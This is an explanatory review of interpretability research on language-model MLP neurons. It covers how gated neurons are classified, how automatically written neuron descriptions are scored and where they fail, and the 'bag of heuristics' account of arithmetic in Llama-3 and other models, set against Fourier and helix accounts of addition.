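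Gerstner and Schütze found no link to "again" in the strongest activations of either sign. They found it where both dot products are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens and makes the activation positive. The top examples there are places where "again" would fit, such as after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's overall top activations would miss them. Swish can contribute only −0.28, so even 1.58 requires an up dot product of about −5.7. The neuron probably slightly promotes "again" when it is already a plausible next word, but the paper reports no ablation to show that the model's predictions depend on the neuron.

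Collecting the data took about five days on one A100 GPU for this one model, and the website shows only a few selected neurons.

### Output weights on their own

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for readable neurons by measuring the kurtosis and skew of each neuron's token scores under the logit lens. These statistics describe the shape of the score distribution, so they did not have to inspect every neuron's scores. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, so a few extreme values raise it sharply. Skew is the average third power, and its sign shows which side the extreme values are on.

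If the scores for 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their kurtosis is 3. If 50 tokens scored 10 instead, the kurtosis would rise to about 11, even though the scores for the other 99.9% of the vocabulary would be unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron with high kurtosis and positive skew a prediction neuron, because it promotes a small set of tokens. They call a neuron with high kurtosis and negative skew a suppression neuron.

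This works for GPT-2, where strong activations are always positive. In a gated model, a neuron with positive skew suppresses its tokens whenever its activation is negative, so the signs of the skew and the activation have to be interpreted together. One OLMo-7B neuron that Gerstner and Schütze describe promotes "when" only through negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze also report that the classes based on output weights cover only 1–5% of neurons.

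### Comparing input weights with output weights

Gerstner and Schütze classify every neuron by two cosines, one between the up vector and the output vector and one between the gate vector and the output vector. They treat any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. The sign of the second cosine doesn't matter, because reversing both the up and output vectors flips that sign without changing what the neuron does.

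| Class | Cosine of up and output vectors | Size of cosine of gate and output vectors | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds more of the direction that opened the gate |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | removes some of that direction |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens whatever lies along the up vector |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens whatever lies along the up vector |
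| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the up dot product |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | writes a direction unlike either input |

In the ideal case of conditional enrichment, the up and output vectors are the same unit vector $v$. The neuron then adds $\mathrm{Swish}(p)\,(x \cdot v)\,v$ to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, this multiplies the stream's component along $v$ by $1 + \mathrm{Swish}(p)$. With $p = 1$, the component grows in magnitude by 73%, whether it is positive or negative.

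In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, and the share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between up and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

These cosines are far too large to be chance, since two random vectors in Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072-dimensional residual stream have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But a cosine of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the up vector, so a neuron can qualify as an enrichment neuron while most of what it writes is new. Gerstner and Schütze take this to mean that many such neurons write a related concept, for example by responding to Ireland and adding Dublin. They suggest that enrichment neurons add known attributes to the representation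 of a subject, a step that other researchers had already identified as an early part of recalling facts. Their evidence is that the neurons are in the layers where this step happens. They left the ablations that would test the idea to later work.

The same comparison helps with individual neurons. A conditional enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "well", and its gate and up vectors both respond to "well" although they are nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It is possible because two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third vector halfway between them. The neuron's gate is open and its activation positive only when both dot products are positive. In two dimensions, this happens in a quarter of the plane, compared with half for a neuron with a single check. In the earlier formula, the concept lies along the sum of the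 two vectors. The example is clear partly because Gerstner and Schütze mostly picked case studies whose output vectors had unusually high kurtosis, and these neurons are all in late layers.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found a different pattern in plain MLPs. They trained small language models with plain MLPs and compared each neuron's output vector with the average input direction it responds to. In their 405-million-parameter model, 83% of neurons wrote against that direction, compared with half at initialisation. They also shuffled the output vectors among neurons partway through training, then continued training. The output vectors changed to fit their new neurons' input weights, so the match between the two seems to be learned.

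This contrast is smaller than the class names suggest, because a gated enrichment neuron changes sign when its gate closes. With $p = -1$, the ideal neuron above shrinks the component along $v$ by 27%. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines how MLP blocks partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. In every gated model it covers, neurons whose up and output vectors point the same way did 71% to 140% of this damping while their gates were closed. The figure can exceed 100% because the same kind of neuron amplifies when its gate is open. In the plain models, the damping came from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. In the activation data behind *GLUScope*, a neuron's up-output cosine is also strongly negatively correlated with how often its gate is open. Enrichment neurons may therefore spend much of their time with closed gates, weakening the component they would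 strengthen if their gates were open.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Nobody can read example texts for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2. One model, the explainer, receives top-activating texts and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Its prediction is the average of the eleven numbers, weighted by the probability it gives each:

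$$\hat n(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, P(k \mid \text{description, text up to } t).$$

A description's score is the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the neuron's actual activations. OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model and reported that they were worse than human-written ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. However, scores fell steeply as the model under study got larger, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*.

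Choi and colleagues made the process cheap enough for a larger model, at about $0.046 per neuron, or around $21,000 for every neuron in the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator, generated 25 candidate descriptions for each sign of each neuron's activation, and kept the one with the best score. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

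The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human descriptions of a sample of neurons. The automatic descriptions may not be better, because the simulator that scored them was also used to choose each one from the 25 candidates, which favours wording that suits the simulator. A correlation of 0.61 also accounts for only about 37% of the variance in activation.

The test texts are a bigger problem. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues used the 20 held-out excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of very broad descriptions, but they rarely contain the closely related text needed to detect a slightly broad one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "Texas" and 4 on every other US state. If the 20 top excerpts mention Texas and the five random ones mention no state, the descriptions "Texas" and "US states"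 would score about the same.

This way of generating and scoring descriptions was still in use in 2026, and Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions to sort the neurons in their Dallas circuit. Much of the work on the method itself has moved to features from sparse autoencoders, which are even more numerous than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a single open collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 would need tens of millions of descriptions. Researchers working on features often use tests that need less compute, for instance giving a model the description and several texts and asking which texts activate the feature. This tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active, but not how strongly.

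### How labels go wrong

A label can be wrong because the researcher used only one corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and compared the top-activating sentences for the same neurons across several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset would share a clear pattern, while those from another shared a different one. Someone with only the first dataset would have been confident in a label that the second contradicted. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since any common corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Mixing chat and web text, as Choi and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but a neuron can still respond to something that neither source contains.

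Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether a neuron activates on all the inputs that fit its description and on no others. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether it carries the described concept to the model's output. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. The first result is more damaging because the descriptions are claims about what activates a neuron, and such a claim can be correct even if the description fails the second test.

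Neurons can also matter at activations well below their maximum. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution scores for a behaviour sometimes had activations outside the top range, where their descriptions might not apply. This is a serious problem for circuit analysis, because attribution might select a neuron for its effect at an activation of 2 when its label comes from texts where its activation is 10.

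### Several descriptions for one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, attach concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of whole neurons. They found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to others, but that each concept's activations tend to cluster around their own value, often in a bell curve, with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activation might be near 4 on legal texts and near 1 on sports reports. To suppress the legal concept, their method, NeuronLens, would change the activation only when it falls in the range around 4. They report that this still changes how the model handles the target concept, but does much less damage to other concepts and overall performance than masking the whole neuron.

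Limiting an intervention to part of a neuron's range would usually reduce the damage even if the ranges had no relation to concepts, because it changes fewer activations. Two concepts can also have well-separated ranges even when neither range reliably identifies its concept in ordinary text. Suppose a concept occurs at one token in 1,000, and its range contains 95% of those tokens but also 1% of all others. Then only about 9% of the tokens in the range involve the concept. This may be good enough for an intervention, but "activation near 4 means law" would be a poor description of the neuron.

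In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) keep the top-activating texts but allow several descriptions per neuron. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of what the texts share and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o then revises one description per group up to five times, choosing each time from eight candidates scored by a simulator. They applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions per neuron, depending on the layer, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5.

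Revision raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.52 in the Llama model and between 0.55 and 0.66 in the other two. The baseline was the same system without its revision step, so these gains don't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one good description would. The only comparison with Choi and colleagues' method is a table of example descriptions.

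The number of descriptions isn't a reliable count of a neuron's meanings either. One Llama neuron gets three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world. These are nested versions of one idea. The older method described the same neuron as responding to US cities, mostly ones with universities, which seems at least as informative. *NeuronScope* also starts from high activations, so it would probably miss a pattern like the one for "again" in OLMo-7B.

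## Neurons as arithmetic rules: the bag-of-heuristics study

Nikankin and colleagues combined these methods to study arithmetic. They patched large components and then single neurons, mapped what the important neurons respond to, read their output weights with the logit lens, and ablated groups of neurons to test the labels. They concluded that a language model answers a problem such as "226 − 68 =" with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a difference between 150 and 180, and some of them slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. These small increases add up, so the right answer, 158, gets the highest logit.

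### How the numbers reach the last position

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama-3-8B, and didn't fine-tune any of them on arithmetic. Every prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. Llama-3 has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step at the equals sign. The numbers in the prompts range from 0 to 300, and division ignores the remainder. They left out problems whose answers are negative or need more than one token. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, all of which the model answers correctly.

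For "226 − 68 =", the second prompt in a patching pair might be "21 + 17 =". The researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at one position at a time. They scored the effect with the measure that Naganna and colleagues later reused. Here it combines the changes in the probabilities of 158 and 38. The two prompts differ in both numbers and in the operator, so a component with a high score may carry any of the three. Computing the score from logits instead of probabilities changed its scale, but the same components still scored highest.

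Very few heads had a large effect, and three of them improved the circuit for all four operators. Head 2 in layer 2 copies information to the last position from the operator, head 13 in layer 15 from the second number, and head 21 in layer 16 from the first number. When the researchers blocked all earlier attention into the position that each head reads, the circuit worked as well as before. In "226 − 68", for example, the head that reads the second number apparently needs to copy only the 68, not the result of any subtraction the model could have started at that position.

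The first MLP block adds information about each number before the heads copy it. Its important neurons respond to properties of a single number. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Keeping only 1% of the neurons in this block was enough for the circuit to work.

The combined circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96. It includes every MLP block and, going by the lists of heads for each operator, 22 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, but multiplication needs 20 and still reaches a faithfulness of only 0.90.

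Faithfulness is based on the same lenient logit ratio that Naganna and colleagues used, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. If the fully ablated model scores 0.5 on that ratio and the circuit scores 0.98, faithfulness is 0.96 even though a wrong answer has the largest logit. Because ablated components keep their average activation, a component that only signals that a number should come next can be left out of the circuit without affecting the result.

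To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 numbers. It succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 on. This fits the head results, because in Llama-3 a layer's attention heads act before its MLP block, and the head that brings the first number is in layer 16. If those three heads are the main route, layer 16's MLP block is the first to receive both numbers and the operator.

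### Two hundred neurons per layer

The researchers next patched single neurons at the last position in layers 16 to 31 and found that only a few in each layer had a large effect. They kept the 200 neurons with the highest average effect in each layer, about 1.4% of the layer, and replaced the activations of the rest with their means. The circuit still had high faithfulness for all four operators. Because the earlier MLP blocks were left intact, this result shows that 3,200 neurons are enough for the second half of the computation, given the full output of the first half.

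Each operator has its own set of 3,200 important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of each set is unique to its operator, but this seems too high. The appendix that gives this figure also reports that two operators' sets overlap by 54% on average, measured as intersection divided by union. Two sets of 3,200 with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. That leaves about 30% of one operator's neurons outside the other's set, and the share found in no other operator's set can't be larger than that. Treating the operators separately still makes sense, because the same neuron can respond to different patterns in addition and in multiplication.

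### Direct and indirect heuristics

For each of these neurons, the researchers plotted its activation against the two numbers in the prompt and used the logit lens to list the numbers that its output vector promotes. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates strongly on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", and its output vector promotes the numbers in that range. They call this a direct heuristic, meaning that the neuron's activation depends on both numbers in the prompt and its output vector promotes the corresponding answers.

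In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on only one of the numbers, and the output vector often promotes nothing related to the answer. Neuron 360 in layer 16 responds to subtraction problems in which the second number ends in 8. The numbers it promotes most are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with subtracting a number that ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons write features for later layers to use. In this case, the first MLP block could mark 68 as ending in 8, head 13 in layer 15 could copy the mark to the last position, and neuron 360 could respond to it, but the study doesn't test connections between individual neurons.

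The researchers looked at many activation maps and arrived at five types of heuristic. The first three can apply to either number in the prompt or to the answer.

| Type | Condition | Example neuron | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | the value lies in an interval | layer 31, neuron 9208: sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | the value has a certain remainder when divided by some number | layer 30, neuron 9988: products divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546 |
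| Pattern | the value has certain digits in certain places | layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers in the prompt are equal | layer 30, neuron 8806: subtraction | 0, 000, 00 |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four listed values (division only) | layer 24, neuron 9306: 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

The rules in the table determine an answer together, because their effects on the logits add up. Suppose that on "226 − 68 =" one neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180, another promotes answers that end in 8, and a third promotes answers with 5 as the tens digit. Each adds 0.5 to the logits of the numbers that fit. Then 158 gains 1.5, while 168, 157 and 258 each fit two rules and gain 1.0. A lead of 0.5 makes 158 only about 1.6 times as likely as each of those three. With ten such neurons for each rule, the lead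 is 5 and 158 is about 150 times as likely. The study calls the rules a "bag" because the model doesn't have to apply them in any order.

### How the classifier assigns a rule

Nikankin and colleagues automated the labelling. Their procedure decides, for example, whether neuron 2850 in layer 29 is a direct heuristic for sums between 150 and 180.

1. Run every addition problem with numbers from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activation in a grid, with one cell per problem.
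2. Use the logit lens to find how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes each number, and fill a second grid with the score of each problem's right answer. The cells for 1 + 150 and 2 + 149 both get the score of 151.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. The product estimates how much the neuron raises the right answer's logit on each problem.
4. Count the problems that fit the rule, call that number $k$, and list the $k$ problems with the highest products.
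5. Find the share of the listed problems that fit the rule. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For an indirect heuristic, the procedure skips steps 2 and 3 and ranks the problems by activation alone. A neuron can get several labels. In this example, 5,146 of the 90,601 addition problems have a sum between 150 and 180, so about 3,090 of the neuron's top 5,146 problems must have a sum in that range for the neuron to get the label.

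The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers couldn't see a clear pattern in the activation maps of the remaining neurons either. They had no correct labels to compare with, so they chose the threshold of 0.6 by manually estimating how many wrong and missed labels each value would give.

The threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the rule would score about 0.06 on the range from 150 to 180, because about 6% of all sums fall there. The same neuron would score about 0.50 on the rule "the first number is even", so a slight preference for even numbers is enough for a label. For division, one of the ranges is 0 to 100, which includes the answers to 99.7% of the problems. The procedure as published would give this label to every neuron. But the study shows a division neuron that matched none of the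 rules, so the actual code presumably handles such ranges differently.

Multiplying the two grids can also give a neuron a misleading label. Suppose a neuron has the same positive activation on every addition problem, and its output vector promotes the numbers from 150 to 180. The product is highest on problems with those sums, so the neuron gets the same label as one that responds only to them, even though it would push the answer to every problem towards that range. The patching step should remove most such neurons, because replacing a constant activation with its value from another addition problem has no effect. Still, a "direct heuristic" label is only indirect evidence about what activates the neuron.

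A label can also be too broad. The procedure labels neuron 1647 in layer 29 as promoting differences divisible by 8. The ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384 and 336, are all divisible by 16. If the neuron promoted all multiples of 8 equally, all ten would be divisible by 16 in only about one in a thousand cases.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same procedure on addition in Llama-3-8B. They tested the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects against 30 rules, one for each possible value of the answer's ones, tens and hundreds digits. Only 66 of the neurons matched any rule, which they take as a sign that the method misses most of what the neurons do. But a lower rate is expected with so few rules and none that cover ranges, and their result mainly shows how much the 91% depends on the choice of rules.

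They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons, and it identified each digit of the answer with over 90% accuracy. The neurons therefore encode the digits together, even though most of them match no digit rule individually. Some of this information may be in activations below the maximum, which the rule-matching procedure ignores once it has its list of top problems.

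### Removing the neurons for one rule

To test whether the labelled neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time and set all the neurons labelled with it to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the intact model answers correctly. The table gives the averages over all rules.

| Operator | Accuracy on problems that fit the removed rule | Accuracy on problems that don't |
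|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The labels are informative for addition and subtraction, where the two columns differ by 30 and 24 points. For multiplication the gap is only 9 points. Removing a rule's neurons also lowers performance on unrelated problems by 9 to 14 points, so the neurons don't serve only that rule.

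Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on matching problems fell by an average of 29 points, from an original 95%. That 95% is the model's accuracy on all valid problems, but the tested problems were ones it had answered correctly, so their baseline is 100%. Measured from that baseline, the average drop in the table is about 30 points.

On average, then, the model still answers about 70% of the matching problems correctly without the rule's neurons. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons have low recall, meaning they are inactive on many problems that fit their rule, so removing them has no effect on those problems. Second, each problem fits several rules, so the neurons for the other rules can still make the right answer the most likely. The ranges also overlap, so without the neurons for 150 to 180, those for 130 to 160 can still favour 158 over 258.

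This experiment tests whether the answers depend on the neurons, but provides little evidence about what the neurons write. Setting a neuron to zero has a larger effect on problems where it is strongly active. So if the label correctly describes when an important neuron is active, removing that neuron will usually do more damage on the matching problems, whichever numbers its output vector promotes.

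### Removing the neurons for one problem

In the second experiment, the researchers took a single problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and listed every rule that the two numbers or the right answer fit. They then ablated the neurons that had scored highest on those rules. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules the problem didn't fit. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matching neurons, and the gap grew as they ablated more neurons, up to about 80 per layer. Llama-3-70B showed the same effect.

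This is stronger evidence than removing one rule at a time. The control neurons also come from the set that matters for the operator, so the difference can't be due to comparing important neurons with idle ones. A researcher who knows only the labels and the problem can therefore predict which neurons the model needs for that problem. However, the control neurons were probably less active on the problem, so this experiment, like the first, doesn't show that each neuron pushes towards the numbers named in its label.

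Du and colleagues tested that more directly by trying to make the model give a particular wrong answer. To change an answer's last digit from 6 to 7, they set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero, then set the 50 most important for "ends in 7" to their average activations on problems with answers ending in 7. They used their linear classifier's weights to identify the most important neurons for each digit.

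Averaged over all pairs of digits, this gave the intended ones digit in 81% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68%. For the hundreds digit it worked in only 39%, even with 100 neurons instead of 50. Success also depended on which digits were involved. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30% of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average for the ones digit was 49%. For subtraction in Llama-3-8B it was 61%, using 150 neurons for each digit.

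If the neurons merely had to be active for the model to calculate properly, changing their activations would mostly produce random errors, so the steering results support the claim that groups of neurons promote particular digits. They don't show that each neuron does so, because one change can involve up to 100 of the 320 neurons. Zeroing all 320 reduced accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, although Nikankin and colleagues needed ten times as many neurons to keep the model working.

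### Why the model gets some problems wrong

Llama-3-8B makes mistakes even on these small problems, correctly answering 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. A problem might match too few heuristic neurons, or the matching neurons might not promote the right answer strongly enough.

The researchers compared 50 problems that the model answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation, that errors occur because too few heuristic neurons match the problem. To test the second, that the matching neurons promote the right answer too weakly, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its output vector's score for the right answer and summed the products. The sum was slightly higher for the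 problems that the model answers correctly. They conclude that the model's errors come mainly from weak promotion of the right answer.

This is fairly weak evidence, because the difference and the samples are both small. The total also leaves out how much the same neurons promote wrong answers. A problem where they add 10 to the right answer's logit and 11 to a competitor's looks better on this measure than one where they add 8 and 3, but the model gets the first wrong. Judging by the accuracies and the number of valid problems, division accounts for more than half of the model's errors but under 40% of its correct answers. If the researchers sampled from all operators together, part of the difference may be between division and the other operators.

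A result from Du and colleagues fits the second explanation better. In their data, the model got the ones digit wrong on 388 addition problems, and steering 50 neurons corrected 213 of them. Changing the activations of the model's existing neurons was therefore enough to produce the right digit in more than half of these cases.

### Training checkpoints and other models

A model might calculate in some other way early in training and acquire heuristics later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public. They examined checkpoints at 10,000-step intervals, from the final one at step 143,000 back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered the model good at arithmetic.

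The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already had their final label rose steadily across training checkpoints. Other neurons had a heuristic label at an earlier checkpoint and later lost it, but they mattered less. On average, the heuristic neurons that a checkpoint shared with the final model accounted for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons at that checkpoint contributed to performance.

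Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the experiment on single problems at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered problems per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at each checkpoint, far lower than removing random heuristic neurons did. They say on their project page that this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

The experiment does count against a second mechanism that works independently of these neurons, because such a mechanism would have kept accuracy up after their removal. But it can't exclude an algorithm that runs through the same neurons, and it provides no evidence about the first 23,000 steps. The accuracies of the four models also show that Pythia-6.9B is a poor example of a model that can do arithmetic.

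| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Layer from which the answer is readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | 16 of 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 39 of 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% | 14 of 32 |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% | 17 of 28 |

Pythia's 75% on division is weak evidence that it can divide, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. The finding about training comes from a model that fails on most additions and nearly all subtractions, and a model that learns to calculate well might develop differently.

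The mechanism is broadly similar in all four models. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, the answer becomes readable about halfway through the layers, and a small share of the later neurons is enough to produce it. In every model, removing the neurons that match a problem does more damage than removing others, but the effect is clearer in the two Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B has a more developed set of heuristics because of its size and more modern training. Pythia and GPT-J have ungated MLPs, so the result doesn't depend on gated neurons.

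### Is it neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model does arithmetic by combining many memorised rules, rather than by recalling individual answers or following a general procedure.

The case against pure memorisation is good. A neuron that responds to all differences between 150 and 180 covers thousands of problems, and memorising individual answers wouldn't require such a neuron. Some of the other heuristics look more like stored answers, though. Multi-result neurons promote a set of answers such as 1, 2, 7 and 8, which there is no arithmetical reason to group together. The procedure also builds this set from the answers that the neuron promotes most, so the rule fits the neuron by construction. The study didn't compare problems that are common in the training data with rare ones, which would have tested memorisation more directly.

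Whether the model uses an algorithm depends partly on what counts as one. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so a model that always found the right interval of ten and the right last digit would always find the right answer. Many people would call that an algorithm, though an unusual one. The model's rules are too unreliable for that. Neurons are inactive on some problems that fit their rule, and their output vectors promote some fitting answers more than others. The imperfect recall that weakens the labels is therefore also evidence that the model doesn't follow an exact procedure.

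The direct heuristics also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron can't respond to differences between 150 and 180 unless its inputs contain something close to the difference. A gated neuron could get this from its input weights. Suppose that the residual stream represents the size of each number along its own direction, write $d$ for the first number minus the second, and let the two dot products be

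$$p = \frac{d - 145}{10}, \qquad q = \frac{185 - d}{10}.$$

For "226 − 68 =", $d$ is 158, so $p$ is 1.3, $q$ is 2.7 and the activation is about 2.8. At $d = 100$ the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.4. At $d = 250$ the activation is strongly negative, which correctly lowers the logits of the numbers between 150 and 180. The neuron's input weights carry out a subtraction, though its activation map looks like a simple rule. It is an open question whether real neurons work like this, because the study describes when neurons are active but doesn't trace how their input weights produce that activity. A rule about the last digit would need a different representation of the numbers, one that repeats every ten, and rival accounts of arithmetic in language models focus on such representations.

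Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, after looking at activation maps for patterns that people can recognise. A neuron that implements one step of an unfamiliar algorithm might look like a range or remainder rule to someone using these categories, or like noise. There are also many rules to match. The modulo type alone has 249, because each of its 83 combinations of divisor and remainder can apply to either number or to the answer. The study doesn't report how many unimportant neurons, or neurons from an untrained model, would match at least one rule, so it's hard to say how surprising the 91% is. The ablation experiments are better evidence for the labels, since their results could have contradicted them. Naganna and colleagues later applied the same 0.6 procedure to word problems and Python code.

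The study's other stated limit is the tokeniser. Llama-3 receives 226 as a single token, so it has to learn separately that the number ends in 6. Column subtraction, as taught in school, works on one digit at a time and carries or borrows between columns. A model that reads and writes single digits might learn this method much more easily. The models in the study also had to give the whole answer in one step, without writing down intermediate results.

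## Whether the arithmetic roles survive other descriptions and formats

Nikankin and colleagues left open how a sum gets into a neuron's inputs. Other researchers started from how models represent numbers and describe addition differently, as combining waves, rotating a helix, working digit by digit, or pairing a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If one of these descriptions is right, a label such as "sums that end in 3" may describe only one neuron's part in a computation that several neurons share. The label may also hold only for certain prompt formats, because the neuron could do something else when the same sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python.

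### Waves and helices

A Fourier decomposition expresses a list of scores, one for each number from 0 to 520, as a sum of waves with different periods. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. A wave of period 520 rises and falls once over the whole range, so it indicates rough size.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied this to GPT-2-XL, which they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. They used the logit lens to turn the output of each attention layer and MLP block into scores for the numbers. Both kinds of output contained strong short waves, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but only the MLP outputs also had strong long ones. Removing the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones gave these accuracies:

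| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP blocks only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLP blocks made the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from attention made them off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out its remainders.

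MLP neurons that respond to last digits may still matter despite this result, because the filter removes only the waves visible through the logit lens. An MLP block could work out a last digit and write it in a form that a later head converts into number scores, and the filter would not remove it. The MLP blocks' short waves also matter more than one would conclude from the 98.1% result. Removing only attention's short waves leaves accuracy at 78%, but removing the MLP blocks' as well lowers it to 27%.

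The waves seem to come from pretraining on ordinary text. The same model trained on addition from scratch had no strong short waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They model a number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of four periods:

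$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

The fitted matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the replacement was the real residual stream, 6.13 when it was the nine directions with the most variance, and 3.09 when it was a polynomial.

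Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotation, like moving a clock hand to find the time five hours after nine. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their mean values. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a line and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept roughly 75% of the performance.

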